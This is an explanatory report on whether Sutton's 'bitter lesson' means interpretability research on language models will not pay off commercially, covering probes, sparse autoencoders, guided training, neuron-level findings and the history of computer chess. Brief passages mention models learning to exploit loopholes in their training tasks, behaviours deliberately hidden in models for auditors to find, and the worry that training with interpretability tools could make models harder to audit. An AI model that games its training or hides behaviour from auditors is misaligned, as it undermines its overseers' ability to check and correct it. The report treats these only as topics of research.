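# The bitter lesson as an argument that interpretability will not pay off commercially

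## The argument and the terms it uses

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit more computation have outperformed, in the long run, methods that build in human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), published it as a short essay in March 2019. Researchers have since cited it in disputes over what is worth working on, and some apply it to commercial decisions. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell access to very large neural networks whose inner workings nobody fully understands. All three also employ people to study those workings, a field called interpretability. These researchers argue that if increasing scale continues to improve AI more than understanding it does, interpretability will earn the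 companies little, and the money would be better spent on data centres.

### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective "by a large margin". Its two examples are search, in which a program tries many possible moves or answers, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself from data or experience. Both keep improving with more computation, and neither depends on the particulars of one domain.

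Sutton's explanation is economic. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a trend whose best-known form is Moore's law. Researchers tend to plan projects as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves human knowledge of the problem as almost the only thing they can add. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, so relying on human knowledge can be a poor choice for the field even when it is sensible for the project.

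Sutton describes a pattern of four steps:

1. Researchers build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it gives the researchers satisfaction.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

His cases are computer chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

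Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do in practice, because "time spent on one is time not spent on the other", researchers become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. His second lesson is that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods that let a system discover these things for itself.

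People who use the bitter lesson against interpretability are extending it to two subjects the essay does not discuss, profit and the examination of networks after training.

### What interpretability researchers do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Engineers choose the process and the data, but not what the network computes as a result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch aimed at identifying the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour.

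The raw material is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

These numbers are hard to interpret one by one. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's researchers found some individual neurons in language models that stood for a recognisable word or concept, but that most responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. The researchers' explanation was that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that each correspond to one concept.

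A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without a list of concepts prepared in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature in the dictionary, each *f* is the strength of that feature on the present input, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match *h* closely and nearly all the strengths to be zero. Having so few active features makes the result readable, since a person can look at just the ones active on a given sentence. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and look for what they have in common, though they now often have another AI system do this. With this method Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized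 commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the dictionary probably covered only a fraction of them.

A probe is a narrower and far cheaper tool, a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects one property chosen beforehand, such as whether a statement is false or a request harmful. The researcher records the activations *h* on labelled examples and fits weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score *w*·*h* + *c* is high when the property is present. Researchers first used probes widely between 2016 and 2019, to find out whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues caution that finding information in the activations does not establish that the model uses it. This may not matter much to a company that only wants an alarm, because an alarm that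 works is useful whatever the model does with the information. A simple probe also adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the engineer picks a direction *v* that corresponds to a concept and replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. For example, Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

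Researchers also trace how features act on one another in chains called circuits. When a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas. The Texas feature and "capital" together then led to a feature for Austin. As of April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

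These methods differ greatly in effort and scope, so an argument against one may not apply to another. A competent engineer can train a probe in an afternoon, but completely mapping a model's circuits would take an enormous amount of work.

### What would count as paying off

"Commercial payoff" here means that money spent on interpretability raises revenue or cuts costs by more than it would have earned in its best other use. This could happen in three different ways.

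Interpretability could give a company better or cheaper frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that developers now improve their designs largely by trial and error. If researchers could link a choice of data or architecture to its effect inside the model, they would have fewer designs to try, saving labour and computation. The usual measure of such a gain is an efficiency multiplier, the factor by which an idea cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance.

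Interpretability could also make products more reliable without making the model any more capable. A developer who can locate the source of an unwanted behaviour might repair it directly instead of retraining the model, which is expensive and may introduce new faults. Orgad and colleagues describe such repairs as not yet fully practical, but they list several failures that persist or get worse as models grow, including invented facts and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Amodei writes that companies leave AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

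The remaining possibility is to sell the tools or the findings to somebody else. Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability, makes this case in *on optimism for interpretability*. It compares neural networks with ordinary software, which engineers expect to understand, edit and debug, and presents interpretability as the source of the tools to do the same for neural networks. Findings might also sell. Models trained on DNA and protein sequences make good predictions from patterns that biologists have not recognised, and drug developers might pay a company that could extract those patterns. Such sales could bring in revenue even if interpretability never helped a frontier laboratory train a better model.

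The bitter lesson is about which methods yield the most capable systems, so of these possibilities it most directly challenges the hope that interpretability will lead to better or cheaper models. Applying it to the other two requires a further assumption, either that scale will also supply the reliability customers want or that nobody will pay for explanations once the models are good enough.

A payoff also differs from a competitive edge, which is a payoff that rivals cannot quickly copy. Interpretability research has spread freely between organisations. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about whether such research speeds up AI progress, describes how researchers outside Anthropic designed a new architecture, H3, based partly on an Anthropic paper analysing the inner workings of language models. Anthropic had no exclusive claim on that idea, whatever its value. A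 company that keeps its findings secret loses the help of academics who would have checked and extended them.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. In AI research, methods that exploit more computation have beaten, in the long run, methods that depend on human understanding.
2. This will continue to hold for the models that AI companies sell.
3. Money and talent that a company spends on understanding its models are money and talent it does not spend on scale.
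4. Therefore interpretability will bring the company no lasting commercial advantage.

The first premise has a weak and a strong version. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton, on which approaches that relied on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that relied on computation, from a "hard" reading, on which scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is a claim about the past, supported by four well-known cases. It allows many kinds of human ideas to matter, including ideas about how to use computation well. The hard reading would be almost enough to establish the argument's conclusion by itself, but it is a much stronger claim, and Sutton's cases do not establish it, because people had to devise the learning methods that won.

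Sutton argues that general methods won because computation kept getting cheaper. Premise 2 is a forecast, and it depends on that trend continuing. A company that expects general methods to keep winning needs the supply of affordable computation to keep growing, and its models to keep turning that computation into performance customers will pay for.

The third premise proves little by itself because it is true of any expense. Spending on electricians, for example, also diverts money from chips. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the last dollar spent on interpretability earns less than the last dollar spent on scale, but even a small efficiency gain can be worth a lot on a large training run. If a run costs *C*, an idea with efficiency multiplier *m* delivers the same performance for *C*/*m*, a saving of *C*(1 − 1/*m*). On a $1 billion run, a multiplier of only 1.02 saves about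 $20 million, enough to pay for a sizeable research team. Because the saving grows in proportion to *C*, the company that scales most has the most to gain from a small improvement in efficiency. A defender of the argument can reply with Sutton's third step, that improvements from human insight tend to fade as models grow, so a gain measured on a small model may disappear on a large one. The premise doesn't settle whether this happens for a given technique, which has to be tested by experiment.

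The list omits two steps that the argument needs. First, the argument must treat two kinds of understanding as the same activity, or at least as activities with the same prospects. The chess programmers in Sutton's story put their understanding of chess into a program, whereas an interpretability researcher tries to understand a program that learned by itself. Second, the argument must move from performance, the subject of the first two premises, to commercial advantage, the subject of the conclusion. This step is justified only if capability is the binding constraint on sales, meaning that improving capability would raise sales more than improving anything else.

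The word "lasting" also limits what the argument shows about commercial payoff. Sutton's second step is that built-in knowledge *always* helps in the short term. A company that earns good money for three years from a technique that scale makes obsolete in the fourth has had its payoff. Taken literally, the bitter lesson is compatible with a long series of profitable, temporary uses of human insight, and rules out only that any one of them will last. Sutton was writing about the long-run course of a science, and businesses often plan over shorter periods.

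### Who has made the argument, and who disagrees

Written versions of the argument are short. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists the bitter-lesson objection among the sceptical positions he often meets as an interpretability researcher. In his paraphrase, simple systems at scale always beat highly customised ones, and proposals informed by interpretability are highly customised, so they will lose too. Potts rejects the objection because he denies that such proposals must be highly customised. He also notes that the objection tends to combine two other complaints: that engineering fields are driven by results and have little need of analysis, and that interpretability has played no visible part in recent AI progress.

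A comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* states the objection in a form that evidence could refute. The commenter wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none of those advances, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted with scaling. On this view, the bitter lesson applies to almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. The discussion also listed exceptions: attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others), skip connections between layers, layer normalisation and better ways of encoding word order. Every large language model relies on ideas of this sort. If a few exceptions can matter this much, a low success rate is weaker evidence against a research programme than it first appears.

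The best-known exchange took place in October 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It began with a post that claimed nearly the opposite, that interpretability was popular because AI companies expected it to help them build better products. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, meaning an improvement that would not have come, or would have come much later, without it. Gao thought the field was popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, which most other work on AI safety does not.

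Participants raised two objections. One asked how Gao could be sure of hearing about such a contribution, a fair question in an industry that keeps its training methods secret. Another pointed to a less direct influence, arguing that Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, had shaped how a great many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves the work of people who never cite it. Gao answered that companies tend to underfund such diffuse benefits, and doubted that the most important intuitions had come from interpretability anyway. If the textbook comparison is right, the field has produced something valuable that no company could turn into a competitive advantage.

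A participant asked Gao whether the poor record would last as interpretability improved. Gao answered that interpretability would probably start to help with capabilities, but might or might not help more than direct work on them, since mechanistic understanding "has historically underperformed as a research strategy". Asked where that judgement came from, Gao cited the bitter lesson. This position is more modest than the numbered argument, because Gao accepts that interpretability may become useful and uses history only to argue that it is less likely to be the best use of a researcher's time.

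In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was "quite skeptical" that interpretability got much extra funding because companies saw it as a good direct commercial bet. Greenblatt guessed, from personal experience and the kind of work involved, that commercial reasons accounted for less than half of the funding for safety teams concerned with AI takeover. Greenblatt allowed that some spending on interpretability might still turn out to be a decent bet, but doubted it. If the guess is right, large interpretability teams are poor evidence that interpretability pays off commercially, because the companies may be paying for safety, reputation or recruitment.

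Other critics reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that more than a decade of investment has brought almost no returns, and that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a system as complex as a large model. They do not base their argument on the superiority of scale. They recommend moving effort to methods that read and alter broad patterns of activation, which this report still counts as interpretability. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and identifies the valuable part of a language model with the part that resists explanation. That thesis would limit what interpretability can ever explain, whereas the bitter lesson concerns only whether the effort beats the alternative. The paper still expressly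 allows that partial, local explanations have scientific and safety value.

In the essay of April 2025, however, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions. This was a plan, and he reported no revenue from it. Gao's denial concerned capabilities, while Amodei expected the advantage to come from explainable products, so both could be right. Greenblatt's doubt is harder to reconcile with the plan because it extended to any direct commercial use. Amodei also told competitors who did not want Anthropic to have this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves. If rivals can remove the advantage by spending money, Anthropic might not hold it for long.

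## Whether a lesson about building AI applies to studying trained models

Building knowledge into a program moves it from people to the program, while studying what a program has learned moves knowledge the other way. The numbered argument still treats them as the same kind of work, because both rely on human understanding.

Sutton warns only against building human knowledge into AI systems. He writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and that AI agents should be able to discover things instead of containing what people have discovered. His reasons are that the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that the additions get in the way of scaling. These reasons apply when designers restrict what a system can learn. Training a probe on a finished model adds no such restriction, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

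This gap is a problem for premise 1, that methods which exploit computation have beaten methods that depend on human understanding. Sutton's examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and vision are good evidence for a narrower claim, that such methods have beaten those that *build in* human knowledge. That claim does not cover interpretability. The broader premise does, but the examples are poor evidence for it because the losing methods did not involve studying trained systems. The gap does not affect premise 3, about the cost of diverting money and talent. Interpretability may still be a poor use of funds, but a sceptic would have to show that from its returns.

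Research on Alzheimer's disease offers a clear example of reading knowledge out of a trained model. Prima Mente, which studies neurodegenerative diseases, trained a model on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, and used it to predict which patients had Alzheimer's. In Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 podcast interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said Goodfire had examined the model and found that it relied overwhelmingly on the length of the fragments. Earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's had not used that signal. The researchers then built a logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, around fragment length. It recovered much of the original model's performance and did better than previously published methods on a separate group of patients. Balsam describes this as a pilot study.

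No human theory of Alzheimer's went into the original model, so the bitter lesson is no objection to examining it. But people built the logistic regression by hand around one discovery, and Sutton would expect a larger learned model to eventually outperform it.

### Where the warning still applies

Reading knowledge out of a trained model becomes building it in once somebody uses a finding to set part of the next system by hand. Sutton's essay warns against building in "our discoveries", and that warning applies directly, whether people made the discoveries by introspection or by analyzing a neural network.

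Suppose researchers worked out how a language model adds two-digit numbers and wired that circuit permanently into its successor. The successor would add well from the start, but training could never replace the circuit with a better method, however much computation it used. The wiring would probably be incomplete, too. An engineer would need one account that holds for every pair of numbers, but Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explained in the same interview that the circuits researchers have found for addition are traces of single calculations, such as 17 + 54 or 13 + 99.

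Fixed lists of concepts have a similar weakness. A bank could make a model's lending decisions easy to explain by forcing it to base them on twenty concepts chosen by staff. But the model couldn't use a pattern outside the list that predicts default better, and the bank would lose more as larger models find more such patterns. Even an accurate list can separate concepts that a model represents together. Language models tend to represent the days of the week as points around something like a circle, but a sparse autoencoder may list them as seven unrelated features. McGrath complains that an engineer working from such a list might correct the model's behaviour for Monday but be unable to correct it for Tuesday until Tuesday appears in the training data.

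The warning also covers architectures that engineers choose because they are legible, if the legibility reduces performance. A reasonable test for all of these cases is whether the human contribution would hold the system back if computation grew a hundredfold. The hand-wired adder might, but an alarm on a finished model would not, since engineers can train a new alarm for the next model.

### Findings that remove obstacles to scale

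Potts denies that findings about a network's internals must lead to highly customised designs, and gives the example of how models represent word order. Early transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, used absolute positional encodings, which give each position in a text its own code. Researchers studied what transformers learned from these codes, identified the codes' limits and devised new schemes that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough, and that the new ones required no assumptions about how knowledge should be encoded.

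The logic is sound, because the objection is that designs informed by interpretability must be customised, and a single clear exception refutes it. The example also fits Sutton's account of the methods that succeeded. He notes that modern vision networks still build in certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. His essay therefore allows built-in structure that is general enough, and a better encoding of position seems to qualify.

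The example shows that understanding a network can make scale more valuable, but it relies on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts says that interpretability "in a broad sense" guided the work on positional encodings, and he includes free-form analysis that draws on intuition and trial and error. Few people doubt that studying a network carefully can help engineers improve it. The commercial dispute is mostly about whether specialised teams that train sparse autoencoders and trace circuits are worth their cost, and the example doesn't show that they are.

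### Using interpretability to guide training

McGrath's more ambitious reply, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), is that interpretability can shape training itself without breaking Sutton's rule.

Training makes many small corrections to a model's weights, the numbers in its network. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error, called the loss. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. Developers usually find out what the model has learned only by testing it afterwards.

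In McGrath's proposal, intentional design, developers would use a language model to inspect the corrections as they happen, and would choose which ones the model being trained should learn from. People would write a general statement of how the finished model should behave. McGrath says he does not want to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. He argues that the method is consistent with the bitter lesson because it adds computation, in the form of the inspecting model's intelligence, to backpropagation, which he regards as the most general part of neural network training.

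His example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculated how strongly the correction bears on each feature of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature *i* is

*aᵢ* = average over all positions *t* of *fᵢ*(*t*) × (*dᵢ* · *g*(*t*))

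Here *dᵢ* is the direction of the feature, *fᵢ*(*t*) is its strength at position *t* in the text, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that position. The product *dᵢ* · *g*(*t*) estimates how the loss would change if the feature became slightly stronger. Multiplying by *fᵢ*(*t*) limits the score to features that the text activates. A strongly negative score means strengthening the feature would make the text easier to predict, so training will tend to strengthen it.

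Each feature has a plain-language label, so the scores amount to a list of what the text teaches. Besides the arithmetic and the pirate speech, Goodfire's list included unintended lessons, such as starting sentences with "So" and sounding encouraging. A user could complain about the pirate speech in ordinary English, and a language model could match the complaint to the labels.

The obvious next step is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient. If *p* is a vector of length one that points in that direction, the engineer replaces *g* with

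*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *p*)*p*

which has no component along *p*. McGrath reports that this works very poorly. The deletion changes the correction but leaves the loss as it was, and the training texts are still full of pirate words. Anything else that helps the model predict those words will still reduce the loss, and a large network has parts that support pirate speech in many places. Because backpropagation starts at the output, a deletion at a middle layer affects only the corrections to earlier layers. The later layers still receive the full signal and learn the pirate speech instead. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", and in his view gradient descent always wins.

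The alternative is to change the training text so that the model learns less of the unwanted behavior from it. McGrath's example is inoculation prompting, which researchers have used with models that learn to exploit loopholes in their training tasks. During training, researchers state in the prompt that exploiting loopholes is allowed. A model that exploits one is then following its instructions, so it learns less from doing so about how to behave in general. Similarly, the arithmetic texts could include an instruction to talk like a pirate, which would account for the pirate words while still letting the model learn the arithmetic.

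That remedy needs no interpretability, and McGrath concedes that developers could also solve the pirate problem by generating arithmetic solutions in ordinary English. He sees two advantages in his own approach. It needs no additional data, and it can treat each text differently, whereas an inoculation prompt stays the same whatever the text contains. McGrath writes that some algorithms can select from the list of lessons without fighting backpropagation. In the interview he said that Goodfire was withholding some of its work for commercial and safety reasons, which makes this claim harder for outsiders to assess.

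### The sceptic's rejoinders

Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Guided training may still depend too much on us. A language model can read the list of lessons, but the list contains only what the researchers' tools can detect, and Goodfire acknowledges that its ability to interpret models limits intentional design. McGrath names several gaps. Current tools handle curved arrangements, such as that of the days of the week, poorly, and hardly anyone has worked on interpreting the long sequences of actions that models now produce in training. The meanings of a model's parts also change during training, so labels can become outdated. If models grow faster than the tools improve, the guidance will cover a shrinking share of what the models learn.

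Guided training must also save more computation than it adds. Suppose it needs only 1/*s* as many examples as ordinary training but uses *k* times as much computation per example. Its efficiency multiplier is *s*/*k*, and it saves money only if *s* is larger than *k*. McGrath told Cognitive Revolution that some versions add very little computation and others add a substantial amount. He hopes that *s* will be large, and imagined a model learning from one example what would otherwise take a hundred, but he gave no measurement of *s*.

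No one has shown that the approach works on the largest models, either. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, TIME, November 2026) describes a Goodfire technique that uses probes to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way. Goodfire had tested it only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. On Sutton's account, human ingenuity should look good at that scale, since its gains fade as computation grows. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers behind the technique, expects it to work better on larger models because he thinks they represent concepts more cleanly.

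McGrath and Balsam advised against using intentional design on a frontier model for now, partly because they worried that training a model with interpretability tools might make it harder to audit with them later. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs. That work should show whether Goodfire can use its tools to track what happens during a run, which it would need to do before using them to guide one.

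### Whether trained models are too complex to read

Sutton's second lesson, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", is more useful to sceptics of interpretability. Sutton uses it to argue against building simple theories of the world into AI. But if it is true, it also counts against extracting knowledge from trained networks, because researchers should find the same complexity inside them.

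Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point by comparing sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, more than a billion times the size of an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary can preserve the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

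This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but most commercial uses require much less. A lender that must explain why its model refused a mortgage needs an account of one decision. A developer tracing a fault needs to find the parts that cause it. The full description of a model could be enormous and still useful, provided that only a small part of it matters to any one question and the parts mean roughly the same thing each time. Several groups published evidence on this in 2026.

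### The neuron findings of 2026

Researchers had long doubted that individual neurons could serve as the parts, because networks are thought to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's circuits can be described as compactly with ordinary neurons as with autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a behaviour, and the method did not require training a second network.

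In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata went further and argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, which he had helped to produce. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, revisited a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a pointed shape common to both. He also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. In this case, interpretability was a by-product of better engineering and did not reduce performance.

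Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix jobs began with one and took on related ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

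In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers the new work important but partly overstated, and points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The tools and the criterion had also changed, so the increase doesn't only reflect better understanding.

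*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports more direct tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each time the model processed a text, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. On any given text, the model's performance therefore depends mostly on a small share of its activations. AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of what they do. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. They still found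 some neurons with several unrelated roles.

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it matters that researchers elsewhere reached similar results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what each neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked which inputs activate it. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responded to seemingly unrelated questions, about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels, but in both cases it was adding the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

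Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

These findings weaken the claim that trained networks are too complex to read at all, but they do much less to address the worry about unusual cases. A model with a million neurons has two million sides, so 2 to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 sides that nobody understands. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also include serious errors on a few rare inputs, so the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may matter in the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

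Other researchers have criticized Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture" and thought it defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher…* (2026). He also told Hindustan Times that neurons may together do something that their separate meanings do not reveal. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post…* (2026) reports that Potts, though a defender of interpretability, considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

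Potts's criticism came before the November papers, which supply some of the tests the essay lacked. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because saying what one neuron does is much easier than explaining how millions of them produce an answer.

### Whether cheaper interpretation changes the commercial sum

Labour has been one of the main expenses of interpretability research. GPT-2 XL, tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 51,200 hours, or about 25 working years. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model in which researchers needed months to find the neurons involved in a single task. Their explanation accounted for the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly. AI agents can examine many neurons at once, and working with neurons directly removes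 the need to train an autoencoder.

Goodfire argued in 2025 that interpretability should rely on methods that improve with computation and learn a model's structure from the model itself, with language models doing the tedious labelling. If that works, interpretability becomes a general method in Sutton's sense, and a company would no longer have to choose between understanding models and relying on computation. It would still have to decide how much computation to use for training models and how much for interpreting them, which the bitter lesson doesn't settle.

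But lower costs don't make the results more valuable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. A company that knows what it wants to detect can already train a probe cheaply, so using neurons instead saves little money. Neurons are more useful to a company that doesn't know what is wrong with its model and therefore has no labelled examples. In the same study, they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

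Cheap methods are also easy to copy. Much of the neuron research is public, and any rival can apply it to its own models, so lower costs make a payoff more likely but make it harder to keep a competitive edge. Falling costs may also give a company a reason to wait. If AI does the interpreting and AI keeps improving, the same analysis will cost less next year, and a company that postpones it loses only what the findings would have earned in the meantime. If the company expects to replace the model within months, that loss could be most of what the findings are worth.

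## The historical cases in which scale overtook human knowledge

Sceptics of interpretability use the history of AI to predict which research will pay off commercially. Most of the history they cite comes from four cases in Sutton's essay, which gives each case one paragraph and no performance figures. Fuller accounts support his argument more clearly for Go and computer vision than for chess and speech recognition.

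### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton attributes the win to massive, deep search, and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess into computers. Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second.

But a search needs a way to judge the positions it reaches, and Deep Blue's designers took theirs from human experts. In a reply to Sutton, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that the program scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half credit for a column blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a processor design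 conference, describe its speed as "secondary" and state the aim of including every evaluation term in the chess books. Deep Blue's win is good evidence for combining search with expert knowledge, but it does little to show that search could have won without that knowledge.

A cleaner case came twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess. Stockfish, the winner of a leading computer championship in 2016, still scored a position by adding up hand-made features, such as pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a general search procedure used those estimates to decide what to examine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement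 Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same algorithm beat the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws.

AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its advantage came from learning, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games. The two programs played on different kinds of hardware, so the match is an imperfect comparison of methods. Although the algorithm was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

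### Stockfish and Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play as AlphaZero had, became the best in the world, according to the essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* In 2020, Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea of a learned evaluation, adding a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model to their own highly engineered search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only parts of the network's calculation, so the program can update those parts and reuse the rest. This makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new program examined over 50 million positions per second, about half as many as before.

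Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of *d* points gives an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a draw counting as half. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the gain over the previous version at about 130 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 68%. Stockfish overtook Leela, and according to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* it has been the top program since 2020 and can run on a phone.

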